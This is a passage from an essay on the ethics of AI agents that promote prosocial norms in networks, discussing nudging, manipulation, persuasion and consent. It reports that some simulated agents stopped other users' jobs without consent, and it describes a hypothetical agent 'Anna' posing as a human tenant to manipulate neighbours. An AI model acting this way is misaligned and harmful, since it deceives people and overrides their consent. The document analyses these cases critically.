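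It is much stronger when the agent asks the night worker to pay for the garden. She has harmed nobody and would get almost nothing back, and if she agrees, it may be only because she felt awkward about refusing.

### What the public accepts

Surveys suggest that acceptance of nudges is moderate to high in most countries but that people prefer pro-self nudges to pro-social ones, according to the review of earlier research in *The effect of paternalistic alternatives on attitudes toward default nudges* (Hagman, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2019). People also prefer nudges that make them think to nudges that rely on inattention.

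Hagman and colleagues surveyed about 600 Swedish adults on four nudges with an opt-out: organ donation, a climate charge on air tickets, rising pension contributions and cancer screening. They told some people that the alternative was a law with no opt-out, and others that it was to do nothing. They expected the prospect of a law to make the nudge look mild, but in this sample it made no significant difference to acceptance and led more people to see the nudge as a restriction on their freedom. Deployers should therefore not count on gaining acceptance for an agent by saying that a ban would be worse.

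Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, ran online experiments in three countries and found that most people accepted soft interventions by governments. But a substantial share preferred that governments only provide information, even though this would be less effective, and some rejected the choice the government was promoting even though they would otherwise have made it. An agent that openly promotes a norm could therefore cause some people who already follow it to stop.

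It also matters who approves. *Who accepts nudges?* compared nudges towards healthy eating with nudges towards sustainable eating. Of the personal characteristics in the study, only wanting to eat that way for one's own reasons was consistently related to acceptance. If the same holds for agents, much of an agent's support will come from members who already wanted what it promotes and have the least to lose.

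These surveys concern government policies and food choices, so they may not predict how people would feel about a program in their group chat. But they give the owner some reason to expect more resistance to an agent that asks for favours than to one that reminds people about their own appointments.

### Robots that nudge people towards justice and charity

Borenstein and Arkin have examined machines that nudge people for the benefit of others in more detail than most. They focus on companion robots, which have a physical body and a private relationship with their owner, and explicitly exclude chatbots.

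Borenstein and Arkin take their idea of justice from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should have equal basic liberties and that inequalities are just only if they benefit everyone, especially the worst off. They use Rawls as an illustration and don't argue that he is right. Their robot might smile when a child shares a toy, look disappointed when the child refuses, and encourage the child to play with less familiar children. It might also find a free evening in an adult's calendar and suggest helping with a literacy campaign.

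They describe three settings for such a robot. Under "opt in", it nudges only if the owner has asked it to. Under "opt out", it nudges until the owner stops it. Under "no way out", the owner can't turn the nudging off, on the grounds that justice matters more than one person's autonomy. They compare this to speed limiters in cars. They recommend none of the three, but would not let a government force people to use such robots.

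These settings protect people much less in a network. A person can at least refuse to buy a robot, but a resident who opts out of the app's agent still lives among neighbours whom it steers and who may start to expect favours.

A second paper, *Nudging for Good* (Borenstein and Arkin, 2016), discusses charity. The robot might look sad when its owner declines to donate, or suggest a heart charity to someone with heart disease in the family. It would have more success if it could detect a "vulnerable moment" in which to ask. That may be good advice for a fundraiser, but it is also what people fear such machines will do.

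Borenstein and Arkin list ten questions for judging whether a nudge is acceptable. Several are about whose interests the nudge serves: whether the act will benefit the person nudged, whether that person would see it as a benefit, and whether the main beneficiary is somebody else. They also ask whether the person is especially easy to influence because of age, poverty or illness. And they worry about excessive generosity, as when an owner gives away so much that no money is left for bills or the children's education.

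The same could happen in the residents' building. An agent that measures success by the number of favours will probably keep returning to the two or three people who always say yes. An agent would need a limit, such as a maximum number of requests to each resident per month, though Borenstein and Arkin do not propose one.

They also ask who has the moral authority to decide which causes are worthwhile, but leave the question open. It hardly arises if the robot's owner can choose the charity, but is much harder to avoid when one agent promotes one norm to everyone in a building.

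### Whether better behaviour makes better people

Philosophers have debated whether to use drugs or other biomedical means to make people morally better. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have defended the idea since 2008, most fully in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They argue that human moral instincts developed in small groups, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future. Modern technology, however, lets a few people kill millions, and its use by millions of people slowly damages the climate. Greater knowledge and intelligence would also increase the power to do harm. Persson and Savulescu therefore want research into ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, in case education alone proves too slow.

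John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that virtue needs the freedom to do wrong. He took the idea from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes people able to resist sin but free to commit it. If a drug made wrongdoing impossible, Harris argued, there would be no virtue in doing right. He preferred improving people's reasoning, which they can use to work out what they ought to do.

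Persson and Savulescu answered that some people are kind by nature and nobody thinks they are less free for it. They argued that a person made equally kind by a drug would still act for reasons and could still do otherwise. They also argued that it might be worth losing the freedom to commit terrible crimes. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a treatment strengthens a motive or removes an option, and partly on how much the freedom to do serious wrong is worth.

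An agent in a network changes people's surroundings rather than their brains, so only parts of this dispute apply to it. Harris's argument about freedom is a weak objection to an agent that sends reminders, because a resident who wants to keep the ladder can still keep it. It is a stronger objection to an agent that isolates defectors so quickly that cooperating is the only way to keep any neighbours. His preference for reasoning also favours telling residents that most of their neighbours are happy to lend, if that is true, over sending the request when they are least likely to refuse, because only the first gives them a reason to think about.

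Persson and Savulescu's argument for moral enhancement hardly applies here. They argue from the danger of catastrophe, and a missing ladder is not a catastrophe. They also want to improve people's motives. Agents like Hintze and Adami's leave motives unchanged and only make it in people's interest to contribute, which neither side of the dispute would call moral improvement.

This may not matter to the ladder's owner, who gets the ladder back either way, but it does matter if the deployer says the agent will make people kinder, because a rise in cooperation is not evidence of greater kindness.

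Borenstein and Arkin note that machines have one advantage over medical treatment because someone can switch them off. This is only partly reassuring for networks, since switching an agent off would not restore a friendship that someone ended on its advice. An agent can also change how everyone in a building treats someone who never used it, whereas a drug acts mainly on the person who takes it.

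### One agent for everyone, or one for each member

Borenstein and Arkin ask whether a robot's first duty is to its owner or to society. The owner of the residents' app faces a similar design choice. A single agent could serve the whole building, or each resident could have an agent that looks after that resident's interests.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared these arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios, using up to five recent language models. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers competed to get their changes into a software release, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed joint food orders or booked trips. There was never enough to satisfy everyone separately. With Claude Opus 5 as the model, and with the separate agents able to message each other, three of the settings came out as follows:

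| Setting | What the score measures | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked on time and displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user in each scenario made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent honoured it about twice as often as separate agents did.

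Selfishness was only part of the problem. In the computing scenarios, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5's agents acted in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not entered that agent's working context before it ordered.

The agents also differed in how they treated other users. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. As with the garden, the total rose while some individuals lost out, which would not have been visible from the score alone.

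These results favour a single agent, but less strongly than they appear to in the table. The users were simulated, and the agents carried out tasks for them without trying to change their behaviour. In the computing and release scenarios, the researchers had also decided how much each job was worth. A single agent serves everyone well once somebody has decided whose needs come first, but people in a real building will argue about that decision.

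Better instructions also removed much of the gap. In the clinic, telling the separate agents to book urgent patients the same day, and to act on what they learned from other callers, raised their score to 95.3%. In the software release, separate Opus 5 agents that were given the manager's order of priorities reached about 97%. So residents could probably keep their own agents if all the agents had the same priorities. That would avoid giving everybody's private information to one agent and whoever runs it.

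### Who may choose the norm

A deployer who stands to gain from a norm should be able to propose it but not approve it. Deployers are an obvious choice to set the agent's priorities because they pay for it, know what it can do and can withdraw it if things go badly. But they may also profit from the norm. A housing company, for example, would benefit if residents cleaned the stairs for free, and could sincerely call it community spirit.

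A platform already writes rules for its members and can apply them evenly, even to reluctant deployers. It can also see harm spreading from one community to another, which a local moderator would miss. But it makes money from its members' attention, so it may prefer whatever keeps them online. Its rules also cover thousands of communities with different customs, and a support group for grieving parents needs different norms of politeness from a forum for competitive debaters.

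The state has the best claim to decide which norms an agent serves when people outside the network are at risk. Courts can protect the victims of a cartel or a mob when the group itself will not. Elected governments also answer to people whether or not they belong to the network. Hintze and Adami suggest that governments could require AI systems to behave cooperatively, although such a rule did not change the players in their simulation. A more serious worry is that a government with agents in every neighbourhood group could promote loyalty to itself and call it prosocial behaviour. The state should mostly limit itself to forbidding harmful norms, which requires much less power than choosing good ones.

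An expert body is more useful for finding out who would lose from a norm than for choosing one. It could be independent of the deployer and would know, for instance, that friendly introductions did little in the 2020 experiment. But knowing which interventions work doesn't determine which aims are worth pursuing. Borenstein and Arkin point out that the main ethical theories conflict, and that the engineering societies' codes of ethics don't cover whether it is acceptable to manipulate a user's behaviour.

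The network's members have the strongest claim to choose the norm, because they have to live with it and make the sacrifices it requires. They also know things that outsiders don't, for example that a man who never lends his tools needs them for work. If the members have chosen the norm themselves, it is harder to say that the agent is using them merely as means.

The members can still choose badly. The members of a cartel would vote unanimously for high prices, and four residents would outvote the night worker on the garden. So the norm they choose should not harm outsiders or require a large sacrifice from someone who gets little in return, and the members should not be able to vote these limits away. For the garden, the simplest answer is for the agent not to ask the night worker for money. The other four can pay $12.50 each and still come out $7.50 ahead.

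## Telling acceptable influence from manipulation

An agent can serve a norm that is fair to everyone and still wrong people by the way it promotes it. Suppose all the residents agree that borrowed tools should go back within a week. The owner could choose between three versions of the agent:

- The *tie prompt* writes privately to people who lend tools. It might tell a lender that Tom has had her drill for a month and offer to take him off her lending list.
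- The *rules post* puts the agreed rules in the group chat every Monday.
- *Anna* appears to be the new tenant in flat 12 but is a language model. She asks people about their day, says that she has had a hard year too, and mentions how much it upsets her when things go missing.

Most people would probably accept the rules post, object to Anna and hesitate over the tie prompt. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several tests that would explain these reactions. Each test has at least one good counterexample, so a reviewer who relies on a single test will sometimes be wrong.

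### Whether people can still choose otherwise

The usual definition of a nudge comes from Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), which describes an influence that keeps every option open without making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose. Thaler and Sunstein also require a nudge to be "easy and cheap" to avoid, a condition quoted in Dung's *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025). The idea is that people who can ignore an influence without effort or expense will do so whenever they have a reason to, so it mostly affects those who don't mind it.

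But a lie can meet all these conditions. Anna removes no options, and anyone can ignore her. The conditions also cover only the person who receives the message. The lender can easily dismiss the tie prompt, but Tom, who loses access to the drill, can't.

Thaler and Sunstein propose another safeguard, the *publicity principle*, which they take from Rawls. A government should not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. This rules out Anna, because her deployer would have to admit to the residents that flat 12 is empty. But some people will willingly defend bad practices in public. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, recall that Alexander Nix, then head of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, boasted in a 2016 lecture about building a psychological profile of every adult in the United States.

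### Whether the influence works through reasoning

Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010) that influencing people can be objectionable even when it leaves their options open, because people also have an interest in controlling how they weigh those options. Someone who offers facts and arguments leaves the weighing to the listener, while someone who takes advantage of inertia or clever framing does part of the weighing for them, even if they could have chosen differently. Hausman and Welch therefore treat rational persuasion as the ideal and say that other ways of shaping choices need justification.

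The rules post meets this standard, but the tie prompt meets it only in part. Tom has kept the drill for a month, which is a good reason to stop lending to him, but the agent chose to mention that and leave out the afternoon he spent fixing the lender's sink.

In *The Ethics of Influence* (2016), Sunstein defined manipulation more loosely: an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" sensibly allows for a friendly tone or a bit of colour, but it leaves the reviewer to decide how much reflection is enough. Sunstein judges influences by their effects on welfare, autonomy, dignity and self-government, so he accepts that manipulation may occasionally be justified.

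Jongepier and Klenk retell a good counterexample to both versions from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician who doesn't care about the environment learns that voters do, gives them sound arguments for protecting it, and wins office. The voters reasoned well, yet she seems to have manipulated them.

An appeal to emotion need not bypass reason. Anger is a reasonable response to an injustice. If a message makes Tom feel guilty about a neighbour who had to buy a second drill, his guilt may accurately reflect what he did. So a reviewer shouldn't reject a message merely because it appeals to emotion.

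Hausman and Welch separately worry that a government with the power to steer choices may impose its will on its citizens. Schmidt (2017), in *The Power to Nudge*, replies that a government can avoid such "alien control" if its nudging is suitably transparent and under democratic control. A residents' vote on the agent's rules would partly meet these conditions, provided residents can see what the agent actually does.

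### Whether people could notice it

In *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009), Luc Bovens distinguishes openness about a type of influence from openness about each instance of it. He favours the latter, because a government could announce that it uses subliminal messages without making anyone better at spotting one. He thinks a watchful person should be able to notice every nudge, though he does not expect everyone to do so.

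This is one of the easier tests to run. The reviewer can show a few sceptical residents a week of group chat and ask them to mark every message in which an agent is trying to influence someone. They will find the rules post at once, and the tie prompt if it is labelled. They may well miss Anna's messages, because a modern language model gives few signs that it isn't a person.

However, De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist an influence without noticing it. A customer who dislikes fruit will walk past bananas placed at eye level without realising why they are there. An influence that fails Bovens's test is therefore not necessarily irresistible.

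Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. In their view, concealment separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open. A mugger, for example, wants the victim to understand the threat. Anna is a clear case of manipulation by this definition, since she hides what she is and takes advantage of people's sympathy.

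The usual counterexample is a guilt trip. Jongepier and Klenk, citing the philosopher Anne Barnhill, explain that people can know someone is making them feel guilty and still give in. Defenders of the definition can reply that an open guilt trip is mild coercion, or that the manipulator at least tries to hide something. But these replies don't help a reviewer much. If the owner labelled Anna as an AI and she kept lamenting the missing tools, she might not count as manipulative under the definition, even though residents would still have grounds for complaint.

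### What the influencer is doing

Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation by the influencer's intent. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. For example, a belief should be true, and fear should be in proportion to the danger. Manipulating someone means trying to make their mental states fall short of these standards. The standards are judged by the manipulator's own view of them, just as lying means saying what the speaker believes to be false.

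Anna's deployer fails this test because he wants people to believe in a neighbour who does not exist. The tie prompt fails only in some cases, such as when the deployer sends it knowing that Tom has spent the month in hospital.

Noggle's account has difficulty with pressure. Jongepier and Klenk give the example of emotional blackmail, which creates a real reason to give in. If the agent got ten neighbours to ignore Tom until he returned the drill, Tom would be right to believe that returning it would improve his life. None of his mental states need be faulty, yet the agent seems to have manipulated him. Because Noggle judges influence by the influencer's own standards, the account also favours fanatics. A deployer who sincerely believes that a late drill deserves fury could stir up fury without counting as manipulative.

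In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) argues that manipulation doesn't require bad intentions. He regards it as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer picks a method because it works and not because it shows people reasons. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Unlike a liar, who tries to communicate something false, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Gorin's politician would probably count as a manipulator on this account, since she would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had won more votes.

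Developers often let a program try many messages and keep whichever gets the best response. By Klenk's test, this is manipulation even when the message it keeps happens to be true and relevant.

That is also the best objection to the account. If the owner tries two honest wordings of the rules post and keeps the one that gets more drills returned, few people would call it manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk themselves wonder whether negligent influence is manipulative when the influencer has no duty of care. As a practical compromise, the owner could approve only messages that give residents true and relevant reasons, then let the program choose among them by results.

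### Whether a program can manipulate anyone

A deployer might answer that a program can't manipulate because it has no intentions. This argument has some merit. Jongepier and Klenk cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who points out that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating somebody without realising it.

Klenk focuses on the person being influenced, and proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, such as the violation of someone's entitlement to the truth. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Othello's belief would be no less manipulated if Iago were an android. The belief need not be false either, because Othello could still complain about how he came to believe it even if his wife really had been unfaithful.

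This account may be too broad, because it implies that every manipulated person is the victim of an injustice, even a partner who enjoys being flattered. But it is enough to answer the deployer. If residents return their drills because of a neighbour who doesn't exist, they have a complaint whether or not the software intended anything.

### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Tie prompt | Rules post | Anna |
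|---|---|---|---|
| Options stay open and cheap (Thaler and Sunstein) | Passes for the lender but not for Tom | Passes | Passes |
| Deployer would defend it publicly (Thaler and Sunstein) | Probably passes | Passes | Fails |
| Works by rational persuasion (Hausman and Welch) | Passes in part, since the facts are selective | Passes | Fails |
| Engages reflection (Sunstein) | Passes unless it arrives in a moment of anger | Passes | Fails |
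| A watchful person could detect it (Bovens) | Passes if labelled | Passes | Fails |
| No hidden exploitation of weakness (Susser and colleagues) | Passes if labelled | Passes | Fails |
| Aims at no faulty beliefs or emotions (Noggle) | Fails if the deployer knows that Tom has an excuse | Passes | Fails |
| Chosen because it gives reasons (Klenk) | Fails if chosen only because it raised cooperation | Fails if chosen only by results | Fails |

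Anna meets only the conditions that define a nudge, so a deployer who defends an agent as "just a nudge" is defending it weakly.

The disagreement about the tie prompt mostly depends on facts a reviewer can find out, such as whether the prompt is labelled, when it arrives and whether Tom has had a chance to explain. In Shirado and Christakis's 2020 experiment, players could see what their neighbours had just done, which makes those prompts easier to defend than a message about a drill. But most of these tests consider only the lender. An agent might treat her impeccably and still be unfair to Tom, which is a question about punishment more than manipulation.

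Perhaps no single test will ever cover every case. Jongepier and Klenk suggest that cases of manipulation might share only a family resemblance. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, they summarise Barnhill's advice to worry less about the definition and ask what concern someone has in mind when they call an influence manipulative. This seems right for most deployments. A resident who says the tie prompt is manipulative may mean that it is sneaky, one-sided or badly timed, and each of these has a different remedy. Anna has no remedy, because removing the false identity and feigned hardship would leave only a reminder.

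### Why an agent is not like a canteen

The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word *hypernudge* in 2017 for a nudge that software continually adjusts using personal data. A canteen layout, by contrast, is the same for every customer and does not change while a reviewer inspects it. Hypernudge software records what someone does, changes what that person sees next, and records the response. It also learns from everyone else's responses, and the deployer gains data that may be useful for other purposes.

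An adaptive agent might find that Tom ignores reminders in the morning but returns things on Sunday evenings after a message that mentions his daughter, even though nobody at the housing company decided to use her this way. Residents who compared notes would struggle to say what the agent was doing, because each would have received a different message. A reviewer who approved the agent in March would not know how it behaved in June.

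It is uncertain how much more influence an agent gains by adapting to each person. A gaslighter is effective because he knows his victim well, and Jongepier and Klenk list personalisation among the factors that can make online manipulation worse. But they also note that the companies selling it have good reason to exaggerate its effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings. In one study, messages that an AI tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, but in another, personalisation had only small effects.

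Adaptive agents can also change a group in ways nobody wanted. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) describes a simulated population playing the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The simulated people copied whoever earned more. Without agents, they drifted towards offering nothing and accepting anything.

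Cimpeanu and Stewart then added agents that estimated the lowest offer each person would accept and offered exactly that, which rewarded people for demanding more. The agents were also more likely to accept generous offers. With agents in about a tenth of the interactions, some populations became fairer and others didn't change. In the rest, people dealt fairly with the agents but rejected every offer from each other. This last outcome disappeared when the agents held out for an equal split. This is only a model, but it gives the owner reason not to assume that people who treat the agent well also treat each other well.

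Scale also matters. A neighbour can pressure a few people in an evening, whereas a new line in an agent's instructions can affect every conversation in every building by the next morning, so a mistake in that line can affect everyone.

Unlike a shelf of fruit, Anna can seem like a person and appear disappointed. Residents who have told her about their divorce may feel that they owe her something, and the housing company benefits from that sense of obligation. A clear label would presumably weaken this feeling but may not remove it, since some people in the 1990s were polite even to a desktop computer.

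One reply is that people and institutions already shape each other's choices all the time. Sunstein stresses that a canteen has to put something at eye level. Similarly, the residents' app has to list lenders in some order. Landlords send stern letters, and neighbours flatter and sulk. People even admire some of this influence. Jongepier and Klenk mention Allen Wood's example of a politician who skilfully manipulates a heckler into silence rather than having security guards drag him out.

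This reply works against anyone who demands that an agent appeal only to reason, because no neighbour meets that standard. It does much less to justify the agent itself, since an app has to put its list in some order but can work without an invented tenant like Anna. Neighbours who put pressure on others also face limits that an agent doesn't. They get tired, other people can show displeasure in return, and they will eventually need favours. It is fairer to compare the agent with a decent human moderator acting openly under their own name, who could post the rules every Monday but would not invent a tenant.

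### How strong nudges are

Whether this is worth doing depends partly on how well nudges work, which researchers have argued about since 2022. That year, Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, meaning that nudged people scored 0.43 standard deviations higher, on average, than people who were not nudged. If one person is picked at random from each group, the nudged person will score higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

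The figure may be far too high because of publication bias. If 20 teams test a useless reminder, one of them will probably find an effect by luck, and that team is the most likely to publish. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of this bias:

| Nudges | Average effect before correction | After correction |
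|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Changes to the structure of a choice, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Information, such as what other people do | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Nudges with prosocial aims | 0.32 | 0.00 |

An effect of 0.04 would lower the 62% to 51%. Prosocial agents mostly send information and reminders, which perform worst. The result for prosocial aims is less certain than it looks, because the data were about 12 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it was not, but this ratio fell to about 2 when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and found average effects between −0.01 and 0.08. They make an exception for defaults.

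Some nudges can work even if the average effect is nearly zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original and the corrected averages are meaningless because they mix such different studies. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) examines how widely effects vary in Maier and colleagues' model, where the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3. If they follow a bell curve around 0.04, about one nudge in five has an effect above 0.3, and about one in eight backfires by at least that much.

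Replication Index questions whether so many nudges backfire, since 91% of the published estimates are positive. Most nudges might do very little and a few might do a lot, which would produce similar data without many unpublished failures. The published results alone can't show whether this is the case.

Better evidence comes from DellaVigna and Linos, whose work Dung describes. They obtained the results of every trial by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments, so none could be hidden. In 126 trials, the average nudge increased the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The units' trials had about 10,000 participants on average, while the academic ones had under 500.

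Later work has not resolved the dispute over averages. A 2026 review, *Emotion Beyond Bias*, reports a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27, but it fell to 0.004 after a correction for the tendency of small studies to find larger effects, though such corrections can overshoot. The review also cites research in which people's susceptibility to a nudge depended on whether they already wanted the option it favoured. This makes nudges seem less of a threat to people's control over their choices, and suggests that a reminder will work on a borrower who forgot to return the drill but do little about one who means to keep it.

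The owner should expect a reminder to have a small effect, perhaps a percentage point or two, with a fair chance of none. The much larger effects in Shirado and Christakis's 2020 experiment came from changing who was connected to whom, which also changed what people earned, so a nudge alone did not produce them.

Dung argues that a nudge's weakness counts against it, because the benefit shrinks in proportion to the effect while the moral harm usually shrinks less. If a nudge does a sixth of the good its deployer expected and half the harm, each unit of good comes with three times as much harm as expected. Dung admits that this isn't conclusive, since an influence that changes nobody's mind hardly threatens their autonomy. The argument is more convincing about deception, because Anna's deployer has lied to the whole building even if she doesn't bring back a single drill.

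### Honest argument from a very strong persuader

A language model can also simply argue its case, and there is much better evidence that this works. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

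| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

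In the fourth experiment, which concerned prosocial behaviour, people had a conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by about 7p. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, increased it by about 21p.

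The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' messages were about 54 words long and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them.

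If the AI's claims are true, its influence is hard to call manipulation. It gives people reasons, and they can answer back. This passes Hausman and Welch's test, and also Sunstein's unless people have no time to reflect. Klenk might object that the researchers chose the AI's strategy because it had worked best before. But an owner who presents true and relevant reasons well does no more than a good speaker at a residents' meeting would, and people may come away better informed.

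There is still cause for concern, because people respect rational persuasion on the assumption that truth affects who wins. In these experiments, however, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people's sense of having been lied to was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. A typical conversation contained 37 claims in 14 minutes, or one every 23 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check them. An honest agent would therefore persuade people for much the same reason as a dishonest one.

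True claims can also be one-sided. If the agent argues for the courtyard garden, it can cite dozens of facts about the benefits of green space, while nobody argues for the night worker. She could lose the argument even if she is right that the garden would leave her worse off.

However, the effects faded. At follow-up, mostly about ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the conversations about Save the Children had no detectable effect on a new donation. This is only partly reassuring, since an agent in a group chat can repeat its case every week, and a resident who has already paid for the garden won't get the money back when their enthusiasm fades. The participants were also paid to talk to strangers and were giving away a £1 bonus, so the results may not apply to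 larger sums or to conversations between neighbours.

When an agent argues honestly but this persuasively, the problem is unequal power more than manipulation, and the experiments suggest a partial remedy. The owner can limit the agent to short messages at a human pace, check its claims in advance and have it give the main argument against whatever it proposes. Even with these limits, it would argue about as well as a coached debating champion, which is more skill than it needs to get a drill returned. For contested questions such as the garden, it would be safer for the agent to set out the facts for both sides and let the residents do the persuading.

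## Getting consent when influence spreads through a network

Some residents may not want an agent in the building at all, even if it argues honestly. The usual way to respect this is to ask for consent first and leave out anyone who refuses, but a resident who opts out still lives among neighbours whom the agent influences.

### What makes consent valid

Consent makes it acceptable to do something to a person that would otherwise wrong them, as when it turns stealing into borrowing. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) lists criteria for valid consent. Among other things, the person must communicate it, be mentally fit, act without coercion, pay attention, and have true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to. Whoever asks must not mislead them or have power over them. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne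 and colleagues, 2025) adds the right to leave at any time without penalty, which it takes from medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers.

So valid consent requires information, understanding, voluntariness and the ability to withdraw. A network makes each of these harder to achieve.

The owner can tell Tom, who kept the drill for a month, that the agent will send him reminders. But nobody can tell him whether the agent's messages to other residents will lead three of them to stop lending to him, because that depends on what those residents decide.

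It is doubtful that people understand what they consent to, even in simpler cases such as data policies. Singh criticises "notice and choice", in which a company discloses what it does with people's data and asks them to accept it. People accept whatever terms they get, because the terms are complex and they can't negotiate. An effect that reaches someone through a neighbour's neighbour is harder to understand than a data policy.

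Residents may also not feel free to refuse. The landlord who offers the app has power over them, and if the app is the only way to report a broken lift, residents who refuse it can't report one. Refusing may be awkward too, if neighbours don't see why anyone would object to a scheme for returning ladders.

If Tom withdraws his consent, he can delete the app and stop the agent's messages to him, but he can't make his neighbours forget what it told them.

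Refusing the agent gives a resident little protection, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each resident has an 80% chance of accepting the agent and deals regularly with five neighbours. The chance that all five refuse is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, so almost everyone who refuses will have a neighbour who accepts. The owner could instead require everyone to agree, but if 50 residents are each 95% likely to do so, the chance that they all will is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Both figures are probably too low, since people who know each other tend to make the same choice. The owner still has to choose between overriding some refusals and giving every resident a veto.

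Singh holds that, ideally, anyone whom an action may affect adversely should consent to it. This is more than people usually ask of each other. A lender who decides on her own to stop lending Tom her drill doesn't need his consent, because he has no right to it. It seems more reasonable to require consent when an agent does something a person has a right against, such as reading their private messages, deceiving them or passing on information about them. People affected only indirectly are still owed something, because an agent can turn twenty lenders against Tom in an afternoon, which no neighbour could do. They should probably have a say in the decision and some protection from harm, but not a veto.

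### Effects on people outside a trial

The best evidence of how far such effects can travel comes from a trial on X (formerly Twitter) in Nigeria, reported in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026). It used celebrity videos, not agents, but anyone deploying agents would have the same problem with consent. A language model was used to find people who had posted, reposted or liked hateful posts about Nigerian ethnic groups at least twice. The trial randomised 73,136 of these users, mostly in clusters of people who often mentioned each other. During the 20-week campaign, half were eligible to see a 42-second advert in which singers, actors and comedians from several ethnic groups asked Nigerians to stop posting hate. An ethics board had approved the study.

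Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to the videos (p = 0.032). X showed the videos to fewer than half of that group, and Jahani and colleagues estimate that hate posts fell by 5.5% among those who received them. About three quarters of the effect lasted for the next four months. These users' total posting also fell by 4.6%, so the drop in hate posts may be due more to people posting less than to their becoming kinder.

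Jahani and colleagues found no spillover among the participants. They then looked at 400 accounts outside the trial whose posts the participants had often reposted. For every extra percentage point of an account's audience that was assigned to the videos, participants reposted its hate content 2.9% less, and people outside the trial, whom the researchers never messaged, reposted it 2.1% less.

The 2.1% figure is uncertain (p = 0.075), though there was stronger evidence that these accounts lost people outside the trial who used to repost their hate content (p = 0.025). The paper also estimates that hate reposts fell by about half, but this figure is less reliable because it comes from scaling up the one-point effect to the audience shares in the trial. Jahani and colleagues suspect that X's ranking system spread the effect by showing posts to fewer people once participants stopped reposting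 them. If so, the campaign influenced strangers without anybody passing on its message.

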